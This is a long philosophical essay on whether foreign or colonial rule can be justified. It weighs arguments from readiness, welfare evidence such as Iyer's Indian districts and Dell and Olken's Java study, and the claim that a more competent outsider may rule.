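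In December 1906, aged 81, Dadabhai Naoroji presided over the Indian National Congress, the main nationalist organization, and made self-rule its aim. According to a cable report headed *Indian Home Rule*, he asked how an "economically evil and unconstitutional government" could replace self-government if even a good one could not. He pointed out that the Boers of South Africa, who had fought Britain until 1902, were getting self-government while loyal Indians were not. He still wanted Indian self-government to be under British supremacy, as in Canada and Australia. Younger nationalists found his patience hard to understand. In an essay on the Site of Sri Aurobindo & The Mother, Aurobindo Ghose complains that the older generation had expected the British to be angels and protested when they turned out to be men.

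Naoroji's argument from the drain would not count against a benevolent foreign ruler who took no wealth home. Campbell-Bannerman's sentence would, but his government did not apply it to India. His minister for India was John Morley, one of the strongest supporters of Irish Home Rule among the Liberal leaders. Scroll.in reports that Morley told Parliament he saw no prospect of Indian self-government in the foreseeable future.

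The Spectator's *Self-Government for India* (1906) accepted Campbell-Bannerman's principle for the English and most Europeans but openly denied it for Asians, claiming that their history showed them to be incapable of governing themselves well. This is no longer tutelage, which is meant to end. The article predicted that if Britain left, the "warrior peoples of the North" would dominate the rest, which was a serious worry in a country with many minorities. It also stated as a certainty that ordinary Indians would vote against self-government if someone explained it to them. But if that result would have been a reason for Britain to stay, the opposite result would have been a reason to leave, and the article did not suggest holding a vote.

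### Gandhi on English rule without the English

Mohandas Gandhi thought that many Indian nationalists had accepted too much of their British rulers' standard for self-government. He wrote *Hind Swaraj* in Gujarati on a ship from England to South Africa in November 1909, and his English translation, *Indian Home Rule*, appeared in 1910. The book is a dialogue between a reader and an editor who speaks for Gandhi. In the chapter *What is Swaraj*, the reader wants India to have its own army, navy and splendour. The editor answers that this would be "English rule without the Englishman", like wanting the tiger's nature without the tiger.

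Gandhi had in mind parliaments, railways, law courts and English schooling. If readiness means being able to run such institutions, a people passes the test by copying its ruler, and the ruler's way of life stays after the officials leave. He was willing to let the English stay if they adopted Indian ways, and he thought that expelling them would not by itself amount to home rule. Each person had to take home rule for himself, and what others obtained for him was still "foreign rule". This resembles Mill's argument from struggle, except that Gandhi ruled out violence and applied the argument to India, which Mill had exempted.

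A people may want foreign institutions, which is a problem for Gandhi's argument against keeping them. India's constitution of 1950 kept a parliament and took many of its provisions from a British act of 1935. It seems wrong to say that this left Indians under foreign rule, since their own assembly debated the text for almost three years and could have rejected it. Gandhi's argument is stronger against institutions that remain because nobody had the chance to choose others.

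### Resolution 1514 and the international order

By 1960 former colonies had enough votes at the United Nations to reject the test of readiness altogether. Forty-three Asian and African states sponsored Resolution 1514, and the General Assembly adopted it by 89 votes to none, with nine abstentions, including Britain, France, Belgium, Portugal and the United States. The UN's record of the debate, *Declaration on Granting Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples*, reprints the resolution, whose third paragraph declares that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence".

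The resolution seems to rule out even sincere appeals to unreadiness as grounds for delay. A pretext is usually a false reason, so the word alone might cover only insincere appeals, but the fifth paragraph calls for immediate steps to transfer all powers "without any conditions or reservations". The sponsors denied that a shortage of engineers and judges entitled a foreign power to stay. They could hold this without believing that every colony had enough. The transfer was also to follow the "freely expressed will" of the people concerned, which moved the decision from the trustee to the people and would seem to let them ask for a slower departure or a continuing association.

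The opponents raised serious objections. The British delegate said that his government already regarded permanent subjection of one people to another as out of date, but that 14 of its territories had fewer than 100,000 inhabitants and needed to think carefully about their future. Australia argued that without its administration the people of eastern New Guinea would have had no immediate hope of self-government. The majority also gave some weight to the practical problem, rejecting by 47 votes to 29 a Soviet amendment that would have set the end of 1961 as the final date for independence.

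The political theorist Adom Getachew argues in *Worldmaking after Empire* (2019) that leaders such as Nkrumah, Julius Nyerere of Tanzania and Eric Williams of Trinidad wanted more than to add new states to the existing international order. She rejects the common view that they simply extended to Asia and Africa a principle Woodrow Wilson had announced for Europe. On her account, Wilson and his allies had used the League to preserve racial hierarchy. Membership could be unequal, and others could still judge whether an independent state was fit for statehood. Ethiopia joined in 1923 under special obligations concerning slavery, and Italy later cited Ethiopian slavery to justify its 1935 invasion.

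The leaders Getachew studies therefore tried to change the rules under which states dealt with each other. They made self-determination a legal right, planned federations in Africa and the Caribbean to make small states less dependent on large ones, and pressed in the 1970s for a fairer system of international trade. Her account suggests another reading of Article 22, that if a people cannot stand by itself under the strenuous conditions of the modern world, the fault may lie in those conditions, many of which the trustees had created. But as she recognizes, the federations broke up within a few years and the trade proposals achieved little. The legal right survived, but it mainly protected existing states.

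### Native despots

Many of those states became dictatorships. Francisco Macías Nguema won the election held before Equatorial Guinea's independence from Spain in 1968, and within eleven years roughly a third of the population had died or fled. A defender of tutelage can say that the trustees predicted this, and that prisoners gain nothing from sharing a nationality with their jailers. Filipinos have made the point with Quezon's own words. An essay called *The Political philosophy of Manuel L. Quezon* says that his wish for a government run like hell had finally come true, and the Daily Tribune's *Filipino hell, Quezon’s dream fulfilled* (2025) makes the same charge. There were signs of this danger in the 1939 speech itself, in which Quezon told the students that it was almost treason to suppose that Filipinos would be freer under Americans.

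Part of the reply is that despots often inherited their powers from colonial governments. In the same speech, Quezon pointed out that the president's power to suspend habeas corpus, the protection against detention without trial, came from an act of the US Congress that had given it to American governors. Ferdinand Marcos used that power in 1971 and declared martial law a year later. This is an example of what Gandhi warned about. Inheriting such powers excuses nobody, because other governments inherited similar ones and used them less, or gave them up when voters objected.

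Quezon's longer remark offers a different reply, that a native government might be improved. Indian voters removed Indira Gandhi in 1977 after she had suspended civil liberties, and Filipinos drove out Marcos in 1986, fourteen years after he declared martial law. But in Uganda, it was mainly a Tanzanian army, with some Ugandan help, that removed Idi Amin in 1979. The claim holds as a tendency at best, and improvement can take a long time.

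The objection that new states have failed is weakest as a defence of foreign rule. Colonial governments were also unelected and often violent, so the fair comparison is between two kinds of unaccountable power. The failures of new states do not show that another decade of tutelage would have prevented them. A tyrant's crimes give his victims a claim to be rid of him, and perhaps a claim to help, but they do not give the former colonial ruler a right to return, just as a husband's mistreatment of his wife does not restore her father's authority over her.

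The objection is stronger against the idea that independence is enough. Gandhi had never believed this, and the psychiatrist Frantz Fanon attacked it in 1961, warning that native elites would take the settlers' place. The objection also exposes a gap in Resolution 1514, whose sixth paragraph condemns any attempt to break up a country's territorial unity. When the Igbo of eastern Nigeria declared the state of Biafra in 1967, after massacres of Igbo in the north, most African governments supported Nigeria's right to keep the territory. Many Biafrans regarded the federal government as the rule of other peoples over their own, but the resolution protected the borders Britain had drawn.

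## Whether colonial rule raised welfare, and what would follow if it did

The dictatorships and civil wars that followed independence in many countries have persuaded a few scholars that colonial rule did most of its subjects more good than harm. Economists have also tried to measure its long-run effects, usually without meaning to defend it. Any defence of foreign rule by its results depends on how the same people would have lived without it, and neither group has found a good way to establish this.

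### The case for benefit

The best-known recent defence of colonial rule is *The Case for Colonialism*, by the American political scientist Bruce Gilley, published in *Third World Quarterly* in 2017. Thousands of academics signed petitions for its retraction, and the journal withdrew it after threats of violence against the editor. The National Association of Scholars reprinted it a year later (Gilley 2018). Gilley credits European rule in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries with schools, public health, fairer taxation and the end of slave trading, and he thinks anticolonial governments wasted much of this inheritance. He wants poor countries to copy colonial methods of government and, where their people consent, to let Western states take over some functions again.

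His main example is Guinea-Bissau in West Africa. By his figures, rice production quadrupled after Portugal gained control of the territory in 1936 and peaked at 182,000 tons, but had fallen to 80,000 by 1980, six years after independence. Life expectancy rose by almost nine months a year late in the colonial period, and by less than four months a year afterwards.

The decline seems real, but comparing before and after cannot show what caused it. Portugal fought an eleven-year war between the two periods to keep the colony. Gilley blames the war's deaths on Amílcar Cabral, the nationalist leader who began it, although Portugal could have ended it by agreeing to leave. Life expectancy was also rising quickly across most of the poor world in the 1950s and 1960s, in both colonies and independent states, because vaccines and antibiotics were spreading.

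Gilley also argues that colonial subjects accepted foreign rule. They moved to the areas where it was strongest, sent their children to its schools and joined its armies, and Europeans held vast territories with few troops. He quotes Alan Burns, the wartime governor of the Gold Coast, now Ghana, who observed that its people could have pushed the British into the sea but came forward in thousands to serve in the army. This behaviour shows that many people used what colonial governments offered. It is weaker evidence that they wanted foreigners to govern them, because a parent will send a child to the only school in the district whoever runs it. In the Gold Coast's 1951 general election, Nkrumah's party won most of the elected seats while campaigning for immediate self-government.

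Fear of punishment may also explain the small number of troops. Malik (2023), in *Rewriting Colonialism*, quotes a British officer's letter home after the rebellion of 1857, which describes soldiers tying captured rebels to the mouths of cannon and firing.

Other critics attack Gilley's use of scholarship. The political science blog Duck of Minerva accuses him of poor method and of misreading the research. Gilley cites the historian Berny Sèbe for evidence that some African countries now honour the founders of their colonies. But Sèbe, in Cato Unbound's *Case Against Historical Anachronism* (2017), opposes reviving what he calls a "mode of governance based on plunder, forced conversion, and cultural destruction". Gilley reasonably complains that scholars blame colonial governments both for sweeping away the power of chiefs and for making it permanent. Both charges can be true of different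 places, but a critic who makes both should say which governments did which.

The British theologian Nigel Biggar argues more cautiously in *Colonialism: A Moral Reckoning* (2023). He admits that the British Empire committed grave wrongs, including slavery and unjust wars, but denies that racism or greed was essential to it, and he credits it with suppressing the slave trade and bringing peace and investment. According to Quillette's *Colonialism and Its Discontents* (2023), he quotes Hechter's remark that good alien government may be better than bad native government. Hardly anyone would deny this, but it does not tell us how often alien government was good. Psephizo's review, *Can we give colonialism a moral reckoning?*, points out that Biggar does not try to draw up a balance sheet in the empire's favour. His book seems to work better as an answer to people who condemn the empire without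 qualification than as evidence that its subjects gained overall.

Alan Lester, a historian of the empire, found nine cases in which he thinks Biggar misused data, and Biggar has admitted some of them. In the University of Sussex's *On Colonialism* (2023), Lester says that all nine err towards excusing the empire. This is a good point, since careless mistakes would probably go in both directions. But Lester was reading as a critic, and a neutral reader might have found a less one-sided set of errors.

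### The missing comparison

Gilley agrees with many of his critics that the question is comparative. He takes a test from the political scientist David Abernethy, who compares the effects of colonial rule with what would probably have happened without it. The effects that count include material well-being, training for self-government and human dignity. Abernethy thinks the case for colonialism is strong where these effects were positive on balance, and he calls colonialism morally indefensible where they were negative.

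Historians have to choose an alternative to compare colonial rule with, and their choice largely decides whether they find that it raised welfare. Without the British, India might have had a group of strong regional kingdoms that bought steam engines and hired foreign engineers. It might also have had decades of war, or a French government.

Gilley suggests looking at countries without a significant colonial history, and lists China, Ethiopia, Liberia, Libya, Saudi Arabia, Thailand, Haiti and Guatemala. Several of these are poor choices. Spain governed Guatemala for about three hundred years, Italy invaded Libya in 1911 and held it until the Second World War, and Haiti was a French slave colony before its revolution. They qualify only because Gilley's definition of Western colonialism starts in the early nineteenth century and leaves out Spain and Italy. Japan, which kept its independence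 and industrialized, is not on the list. Adding it would not settle whether colonial rule raised welfare, because a state strong enough to keep Europeans out was probably also better placed to grow rich.

The most likely alternative to a ruler may be the wrong one to judge the ruler against. Suppose that France would have conquered India if Britain had not, and would have governed it slightly worse. Indians would then have been better off under Britain, but this would not excuse Britain, just as a pickpocket is not excused because a rougher one would otherwise have robbed the same person. Britain could also have traded with India and sold it vaccines and locomotives without governing it. A defender of British rule needs to show that Indians did better than they would have under that policy, which is much harder to show.

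### Islands and Indian districts

Economists have mostly avoided the problem by comparing places that had different amounts or kinds of colonial rule. *Colonialism and Modern Income* (Feyrer and Sacerdote, 2007) studies 81 islands in the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans, all of them colonies at some time, and finds that those colonized for longer are richer today. Europeans may have taken the best islands first and kept them longest, so the paper uses wind as an instrument, a factor that lets economists isolate the part of colonial history unrelated to how promising a place was. Sailing ships needed steady winds, so islands with such winds tended to become colonies earlier, and wind patterns should have little direct effect on incomes now. Guam, on the Spanish route from Mexico to the Philippines, had a Spanish governor by 1668, while the Spanish largely ignored Pohnpei, where the winds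 are calm.

Bertram (2007), in *Reappraising the Legacy of Colonialism*, reports that in an earlier version of the study, each extra century as a colony was associated with 45 percent higher income per head in 2000 and 2.6 fewer infant deaths per thousand births. The income estimate that relied on wind was almost the same, at 44 percent.

Each century of colonial rule between 1700 and 1900 added about 85 percent to income, while colonial rule before 1700 or in the twentieth century had no lasting effect. Islands that still belonged to a larger state in 2000 were about 84 percent richer than those that did not, other things equal. Bertram explains that such islands receive more aid and that their people can more easily work abroad. These benefits come from the tie to a rich country and do not show that it governed the islands well.

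A larger problem is that the people who are better off today are often not descended from the people whom Europeans colonized. Spanish settlers enslaved the native inhabitants of the Caribbean, most of whom died within a few generations. By 1789 the population of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, consisted mainly of 455,000 black slaves and 40,000 whites. Guam had about 12,000 native Chamorros when the Spanish mission arrived and fewer than 5,000 half a century later. An island can therefore have high incomes today even though colonization was a disaster for the people who lived there first. Feyrer and Sacerdote also think that part of the gain came from the skills settlers brought.

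A study of India by the economist Lakshmi Iyer found an effect in the opposite direction. Until 1947 Indian princes governed about 45 percent of the country's area and 23 percent of its people. Britain controlled their defence and foreign policy but left them much freedom in internal affairs. The British had annexed the areas with more rain and less barren land, so a simple comparison is biased towards the districts they governed directly, which had better harvests after independence.

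Iyer (2010), *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India*, compares the two using a policy of Lord Dalhousie, governor-general from 1848 to 1856. Dalhousie refused to recognize adopted heirs and tried to annex any princely state whose ruler died without a natural heir. Eight rulers did so in those years, and Britain annexed four of their states, which cover sixteen modern districts. Whether a ruler had a son was largely luck, so districts whose rulers had none should otherwise resemble the rest.

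On this comparison the agricultural advantage of direct British rule disappeared. Villages in directly ruled districts were nine percentage points less likely to have a middle school in 1981 and 1991, when only about a quarter of all villages had one, and twenty points less likely to have a good road. In the early 1990s these districts also had about 40 percent more poverty and a third more infant deaths. Iyer repeated the test on states whose rulers died without heirs after Britain had stopped annexing such states, and found no general difference like this. The main weakness of her result is that it rests on four annexed states. When she corrected for the small sample, the overall gap in public services was only just statistically significant.

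Mill put his hopes in trained officials, but in 1936 two-thirds of British district officers had held their posts for less than a year, which Iyer argues gave them little reason to plan a school system. Princes stayed much longer, but Britain could remove them for misrule, and did so in 21 of the 71 states she studied. Those 21 states had no significant advantage over British districts, and Iyer concludes that direct British government was about as good as that of the worst princes. The better princes may have governed well partly because they feared the British, so her results don't show how they would have governed without the empire. Iyer herself says the study cannot show what India would have been like without colonial rule.

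Iyer and Weir (2024; journal version 2025), in *The Colonial Legacy in India*, repeated the comparison with later censuses and found that the gaps in schools, health centres and roads had closed by 2001. They credit government programmes that aimed to give every area the same services. Inequalities that began with British land taxes have lasted longer. In some districts the British made landlords responsible for the tax, and in others the cultivators. Phillips and Iyer (2026), in *The long shadow of British rule*, report that wheat yields in the landlord districts are still 17 percent lower, and that the gap in fertilizer use has grown, perhaps because the government subsidized fertilizer for everyone without favouring the districts that had fallen behind. Other researchers have found that directly ruled areas do better on some measures, such as private investment and equality in land, so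 how direct rule compares depends partly on the measure.

### Sugar in Java and the deaths of settlers

The most surprising result comes from Java, where from the 1830s the Dutch government forced many peasants to grow sugar cane for about ninety factories. At its height, the wider system of forced crops supplied roughly a third of the Dutch state's revenue. In *The Development Effects of the Extractive Colonial Economy*, Dell and Olken (2020) compared the areas around these factories with other places along the rivers where the Dutch could equally well have built one. The areas near the old factories are now richer and more industrial, with better roads and more education. Dell and Olken also compared villages on either side of the boundary of each factory's supply area. The villages that had to grow cane have more schools and better-educated inhabitants today.

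These comparisons are between neighbouring places in one colony, so some of the gain may be business that would otherwise have grown up elsewhere in Java. The gain also did not go to the people who did the work. Famine killed thousands in central Java in 1849 and 1850, while the system was in force. In MIT's *The complex effects of colonial rule in Indonesia*, Olken denies that the study shows Dutch rule was "a net good for the people of the time".

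In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson reached a much broader conclusion. They argued that Europeans set up secure property rights where they could settle safely and governments designed mainly to extract wealth where disease killed them, and that both kinds of institution lasted. To estimate how institutions affected income, they used the death rates of European soldiers, sailors and clergy in 64 former colonies as an instrument for modern property protection. They estimated that the difference in property protection between Nigeria and Chile would by itself make Chile about seven times as rich, when the actual gap was about elevenfold.

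The objections concern both the reasoning and the data. Feyrer and Sacerdote mention one by John McArthur and Jeffrey Sachs, who think the diseases that killed settlers may also keep countries poor directly. In 2012 David Albouy pointed out that the study had no local death rates for 36 of its 64 countries and used figures from other places, some of them doubtful. It also mixed rates for soldiers in barracks with the higher rates for soldiers on campaign. After he corrected for these problems, the link between settler deaths and institutions became weak and unreliable. Acemoglu and his colleagues replied that the link holds if one limits the influence of a few extreme death rates. Their reply is reasonable, but the size of the effect is less certain than the original article suggested.

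The study compares some colonies with others, and Gilley is right that it does not control for the absence of colonial rule. But this point doesn't help his case, because the colonies with the best institutions were mostly places like Australia and the United States, where settlers built those institutions for themselves on land they had taken from the inhabitants.

### Poverty and death in British India

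Dylan Sullivan and Jason Hickel argue that colonial rule in India was a catastrophe whose scale does not show in averages of later income. In *Capitalism and extreme poverty* (2023), they report that the Indian death rate rose from about 37 per thousand in the 1880s to 44 in the 1910s, and that life expectancy fell from about 27 years to 22. They estimate that about 50 million fewer people would have died between 1891 and 1920 if the death rate had stayed at its 1880s level. In a 2022 article for Al Jazeera, they also used England in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries as a baseline, which gave 165 million excess deaths between 1881 and 1920. They settled on a figure of around 100 million.

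The estimate of excess deaths ranges from 50 to 165 million depending on the baseline. The higher figure uses English death rates, which are hard to defend as a baseline because England was fairly healthy by the standards of the time and had a different climate and different diseases. But nobody has reliable death rates for India before the British. The lower figure uses Indian data from the 1880s, after more than a century of British expansion, so it measures only the worsening after that point, not the whole effect of British rule. Much of the rise in mortality also came from plague and the influenza of 1918, which killed well over ten million people in India. Sullivan and Hickel could answer that influenza killed a far larger share of Indians than of Britons, partly because Indians were poorer and had less medical care.

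Their claims about poverty depend on estimates by the economic historian Robert Allen, in which extreme poverty rose from 23 percent of Indians in 1810 to more than half in the middle of the twentieth century. The early figure rests on thin records of wages and prices. The economic historian Tirthankar Roy gives a more favourable account. He attributes the great famines of the late nineteenth century mainly to failed rains and poor information, and notes that famine became rarer after 1900 as transport and relief improved. But about three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, under a government that put the war first. Amartya Sen has observed that India has had no famine on that scale since independence, which he attributes to elections and a free press. His explanation fits Mill's principle that responsibility to the governed is the best security for good government, though it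 seems to show that Mill was wrong to exempt India from it.

### What a benefit would prove

If historians established that some colony gained from foreign rule, this would affect how severely to judge its rulers. Colonial rule in the Congo under Leopold was far worse than in the Gold Coast in the 1940s, and a good theory should account for that difference. For those who, like Weltman, judge government only by its results, a clear and general benefit would count directly against the claim that the rule wronged anyone.

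If colonial rule did raise welfare, that would also weaken some claims for compensation, but not all of them. Courts usually measure a loss by comparing the victim's position with the one she would have been in without the wrong. By that measure, a people that gained overall has lost nothing. But a labourer whom officials forced to build a road without pay can still claim her wages, even if the clinic at the end of the road later saved her life. The gains and losses also fell on different people, so better schools for the great-grandchildren of Javanese peasants do not compensate the peasants who starved.

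Even if colonial rule raised welfare, it would not follow that the colonizers were permitted to rule, since an act that benefits someone can still wrong her. That conclusion needs the further premise that whoever would govern a people better may do so. Abernethy's test makes this easy to miss, because he counts dignity and training for self-government among the effects to weigh. Anyone who thinks that being governed by outsiders is itself a loss can add that loss to the effects, and whether colonial rule was a net benefit will then depend partly on how much weight the loss deserves.

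Gilley says that colonialism can return only with the consent of the colonized, so he does not claim that benefits alone justify it. But he weakens this condition for the early stages, when he says the new rulers would show their legitimacy by their ability to "win compliance from key actors and get the job done", rather than through a plebiscite. The support of key actors is not the consent of a people. In his own historical example, Sarawak in Borneo, the consent came from the Sultan of Brunei, who made the English traveller James Brooke its ruler in 1841. If Gilley means real consent, better government is a reason that a people might have for accepting foreign rule, and they may refuse. If compliance is enough, he is relying on the premise that competence gives a right to rule.

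### Whether to imagine a benevolent colonizer

Philosophers who imagine benevolent foreign rule usually do so to avoid these disputes over evidence. Chan and Bagg object to this in *The irrelevance of benevolence*. They think colonial rule is so regularly linked to grave harm that the link is enough to justify self-determination. Theorists look for a deeper reason because they worry that an argument from results depends on circumstances. But arguments from the value of self-rule also rest on an assumption, that people everywhere value individual autonomy. Many cultures may not rank autonomy so highly, whereas almost everyone agrees that famine and massacre are bad.

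Chan and Bagg add that the thought experiment does harm. It draws attention away from what colonizers did and concedes something to people who deny those acts. They compare it to defending equality by granting, for the sake of argument, racist claims about natural inferiority, which they think we ought not to do. The thought experiment also treats the reasons that moved many anticolonial rebels, such as poverty and the loss of their land, as irrelevant.

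Research on dictators gives some support to the claim about regularity. In *Benevolent Autocrats*, Easterly examines leaders credited with fast growth in countries without democracy. He finds that growth varies far more within a single leader's time in office than between leaders, and that a change of leader under autocracy has only small, temporary effects. So a few years of fast growth are poor evidence of a good despot. The studies of colonial legacies don't much weaken Chan and Bagg's argument, since they mostly measure incomes and schools generations later, while Chan and Bagg are concerned with harms that happened during colonial rule.

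The reply is that the imagined case isolates a value. To find out whether a drug or a change of diet cured a patient, we look for a patient who had only one of them. Valentini's example of Sweden and Canada likewise separates foreign rule from cruelty. The result need not favour self-determination, since Valentini herself concludes that the harmless takeover may not be wrong. Supposing something also doesn't concede it. In 1851 Sojourner Truth told a women's rights convention in Ohio that if a woman had a pint of intellect and a man a quart, she should still have her pint full. She was showing that her claim to equal rights didn't depend on whether women were less intelligent, not admitting that they were.

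The imagined case of benevolent colonial rule also has a practical use. Colonial governments nearly always described themselves as benevolent, and people at home often believed them. A critic who can object only to the harms must first win an argument about the facts, often against officials who control the records. Chan and Bagg can fairly answer that the facts are usually not that hard to establish, and that a public that doubts the massacres happened will not be moved by the value of self-rule. Arguments from harm and from self-rule both seem useful, and it is hard to see why a critic of empire should have to give one up. Quezon used both, saying he would refuse American rule even if it were run like heaven and denying that it could be.

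## Whether a more competent outsider may rule

Gilley's appeal to rulers who can get the job done belongs to an old line of thought. Plato compared the state to a ship whose sailors quarrel over the helm and ignore the one person trained to navigate. Passengers in a storm would hardly ask where the navigator was born. Applied to foreign rule, the argument runs like this:

1. Government exists to secure the interests of the people it governs, especially their basic rights.
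2. These outsiders would secure those interests better than any government the people could form for themselves.
3. So these outsiders may rule them.

The last step relies on the premise that competence gives a right to rule, which people who argue this way seldom state.

### What government is for

Buchanan's test of whether a state credibly protects basic rights rests on an argument in his *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination* (2004). He starts from the duty each of us has to make some effort to see that everyone else lives under institutions that protect their basic rights. Such institutions have to use force, and the duty explains why a person of any nationality may use it for that purpose.

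Buchanan adds that if people are equals, we need some reason why a few of them should make laws for the rest. He thinks that where democratic institutions are possible, only a government that gives everyone an equal say can provide one. This requirement rules out Mill's trained officials wherever Indians could have held elections, but not Valentini's Sweden, which lets Canadians vote. To condemn Sweden's takeover, Buchanan has to rely on his separate rule against unjustly destroying a legitimate state.

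His test also sets a minimum standard, so a state that does a credible job keeps its standing even if a neighbour would do better. His theory therefore gives the competence argument no support where the existing government is merely mediocre. Although his aim is to protect rights, Buchanan generally judges international rules by the incentives they create, and a rule that let the better governor take over would encourage every ambitious state to claim that it governs better. This is a good reason for a law against takeovers, but it doesn't explain well how a Swedish takeover would wrong Canadians, since a bad precedent mostly harms people elsewhere.

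Weltman judges foreign rule by its effects alone. He calls his view cosmopolitan instrumentalism because it counts everyone equally and gives borders no moral weight of their own. *Colonialism, Injustices of the Past, and the Hole in Nine* (Weltman 2020) traces the view to the political theorist Charles Beitz, who argued in 1979 that a colony has a right to independence to the extent that independence would reduce injustice. Beitz accepted that deciding this would require complicated evidence about each case. The right would then depend on a forecast, and the League's mandates had shown the problem with letting the ruler make it.

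Weltman supports the view with cases in which outsiders seem to do nothing wrong. In one, a famine drives a group of Afghans to claim part of Colorado and grow food there, under a peaceful democratic government that respects everyone's rights. In another, the United States has become a dictatorship that is committing genocide, and an international coalition steps in to stop it. The philosophers Andrew Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman offer a case against the view, in which the United States annexes Canada against its people's will but protects their human rights better than before. Weltman reverses the case and says he would have no objection in principle if Canada could annex the United States without bloodshed and bring universal health care.

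An army that stops a genocide and leaves is not governing anyone, so the American case shows less about rule by outsiders than it seems to. The annexation is the real test, and many people will still think the Americans should have had a say in it.

Weltman replies that a right strong enough to protect them would also let a people shut out immigrants, refuse to share its wealth with poorer countries, and secede whenever it liked. The First Nations of Quebec, for example, tend to oppose the province's independence because they expect to fare worse under it. These powers can do real harm, but the right may not include them. A householder who may decide who lives with him must still help a child drowning in his pond. Weltman claims only that people who want both self-determination and open borders have more to explain.

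He also notes that anticolonial movements often argued from results. In its 1930 declaration in favour of complete self-rule, the Indian National Congress said that British government had ruined India economically, politically, culturally and spiritually. But in the same sentence, the Congress first complained that Britain had deprived Indians of their freedom. The declaration reads more like a list of separate wrongs than an argument that the lack of freedom mattered only for its effects.

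One can accept that government exists to serve people's interests and still reject the competence argument, because people may have an interest in helping to make their own institutions. If so, no foreign ruler could serve all their interests by ruling well. Weltman would have to show that this interest does not exist or is too weak to matter against the others.

### Whether the outsiders would govern better

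Mill expected foreigners to govern badly because they did not know the country and were responsible to someone else. The studies of colonial incomes are a poor test of these reasons. A closer test comes from American Indian reservations, where federal officials once managed the forests and many tribes later took over the work.

The US Bureau of Indian Affairs acted as the tribes' trustee and sold their timber for them. American Indians are US citizens and can vote, so this was not foreign rule in the full sense. But the Bureau's foresters answered to Washington, and American Indians make up less than 1.5 percent of the US population. Gover (2006), in *An Indian Trust for the Twenty-First Century*, writes that the trust policy assumed that Indians were incompetent and that their tribes would soon cease to exist as political bodies. *Can Tribes Manage Their Own Resources?* (1991) compares the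 federal government to the executor of a will whose author is "alive and well".

At Quinault, on the coast of Washington State, the officials wanted the tribe to benefit from its timber. According to *The Last Stand*, they lacked the detailed knowledge of the forest needed to run a forestry programme. They favoured large sales to outside companies and often refused individual Indians permission to make small ones. But when the country needed spruce for aircraft in the First World War, they changed the usual procedure and arranged a sale quickly. The officials responded faster to the people who employed them than to the Indians, though they need not have been corrupt to do so.

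In its *Final Report and Legislative Recommendations*, the US Senate's Special Committee on Investigations also found fraud and mismanagement throughout the institutions that were supposed to serve American Indians. It blamed Congress for never fully giving up its nineteenth-century paternalism.

Before 1975, a tribe could complain about a federal forester who sold its timber too cheaply, but could not dismiss him. An act of Congress that year let tribes take over federal programmes under contract. In *Bureaucrats and Indians*, Krepps and Caves (1992; journal version 1994) compared federal and tribal management on 75 reservations with substantial timber. They found that as forestry jobs moved from the Bureau of Indian Affairs to the tribes, workers produced more and the tribes got better prices. They attribute this to incentives, since the Bureau's staff had little to gain from a good price,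 while the tribes' own foresters worked for the owners of the trees.

This is some of the best evidence against the claim that trained outsiders do better, but it has limits. Tribes chose whether to take over, and the better organized ones may have gone first, which could account for part of the gain. Timber is also easier to measure than most of what governments do. Both groups of foresters worked under federal law on land the United States still held in trust, so the study compares managers rather than governments.

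The wider record is mixed. Kalt and Singer (2004) call federal management of the reservations an "economic, social and cultural disaster" and credit self-government with making tribal officials more accountable. By their figures, the poverty rate among Indian families on reservations fell from 57 percent in 1969 to 43 percent in 1979, then rose to 51 percent in 1989, after the first full decade of self-government. The national rate in 1989 was about 10 percent. Federal spending per head on Native Americans was also lower in 2000 than in 1980, even before adjusting for inflation, so it is hard to isolate the effect of self-government. Cornell and Kalt (2005), in *Two Approaches to Economic Development on American Indian Reservations*, argue that the tribes that prospered were those that took back control, and that natural resources and closeness to markets mattered much less. Kalt co-wrote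 both papers, so they are not independent.

Even a ruler who is competent now will make mistakes, and someone has to notice them and be able to make him stop. The philosopher Karl Popper thought political theorists had wasted their time asking who should rule, and should instead ask how people could get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. The competence argument assumes that someone has already identified the better ruler, and it does not cover what happens if the choice was wrong or the ruler gets worse. Quezon's point that a native government might be improved answers both dangers, at least where people can vote the government out.

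Hong Kong is probably the hardest case for this objection. In 1973 a senior British police officer under investigation for corruption fled to England, and angry crowds demanded his return. The next year the governor set up an independent anticorruption commission, and the officer went to prison. Hong Kong had no elected legislators then, but it had courts, newspapers and a government that worried about unrest. Many residents had fled mainland China and had compared the two governments. A defender of competent foreign rule can reasonably say that the outsiders governed better than the likely alternative. But Hong Kong was one city, and Britain had much less success in dozens of other colonies with the same kind of officials.

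### Whether competence gives a right to rule

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the American philosopher David Estlund accepts for the sake of argument that some people know better than others what a government should do, but he denies that this entitles them to rule. He suggests answering an expert who claims power with "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A neighbour who is good with money might manage your savings better than you do, and you would be foolish to ignore her advice, but her skill does not entitle her to take over your bank account.

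Estlund thinks that power over people needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view. Claims about who is wiser rarely meet this standard, because reasonable people disagree about what counts as political wisdom and who has it. He also suspects that any group chosen for its knowledge will share biases that nobody has thought to look for. An education that teaches officials economics may also teach them to mistake the interests of their own class for the general good. His suspicion seems well founded for colonial officials, who came mostly from one class of one foreign country.

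The best defence of the competence argument draws on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority. He argues that a person has authority over you if you would better follow the reasons that already apply to you by obeying him than by relying on your own judgement. That is why we obey a pilot. A foreign government that knew how to stop cholera might likewise have authority over wells and drains. But Raz makes an exception for matters where deciding for yourself is more important than deciding correctly, such as choosing your friends. The dispute is therefore partly about whether a people's choice of its government is more like choosing friends or treating cholera. It probably resembles both, which might justify deferring to foreign doctors without accepting a foreign governor.

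Estlund himself gives a case in which competence does count. After a plane crash, a flight attendant tells an uninjured passenger to help her treat the wounded, and he answers that she isn't his boss. Estlund thinks that she is, for the moment, because it would be wrong of the passenger to refuse, so his refusal doesn't release him. A foreign army that stops a massacre could claim similar authority. But the attendant's authority ends when the ambulances arrive, and it never covered how the passengers should live, whereas colonial governments often began with an emergency and then stayed for generations.

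An instrumentalist can object that outsiders do not need authority. You may stop a murderer without having any right to be obeyed, so perhaps a competent foreign state may enforce people's rights without having authority over them. This works for murder, but a government also decides how much to tax, what language schools will use and whether to build a dam, and justice usually permits several answers to these questions. Permission to prevent injustice does not include permission to choose among those answers for everyone else.

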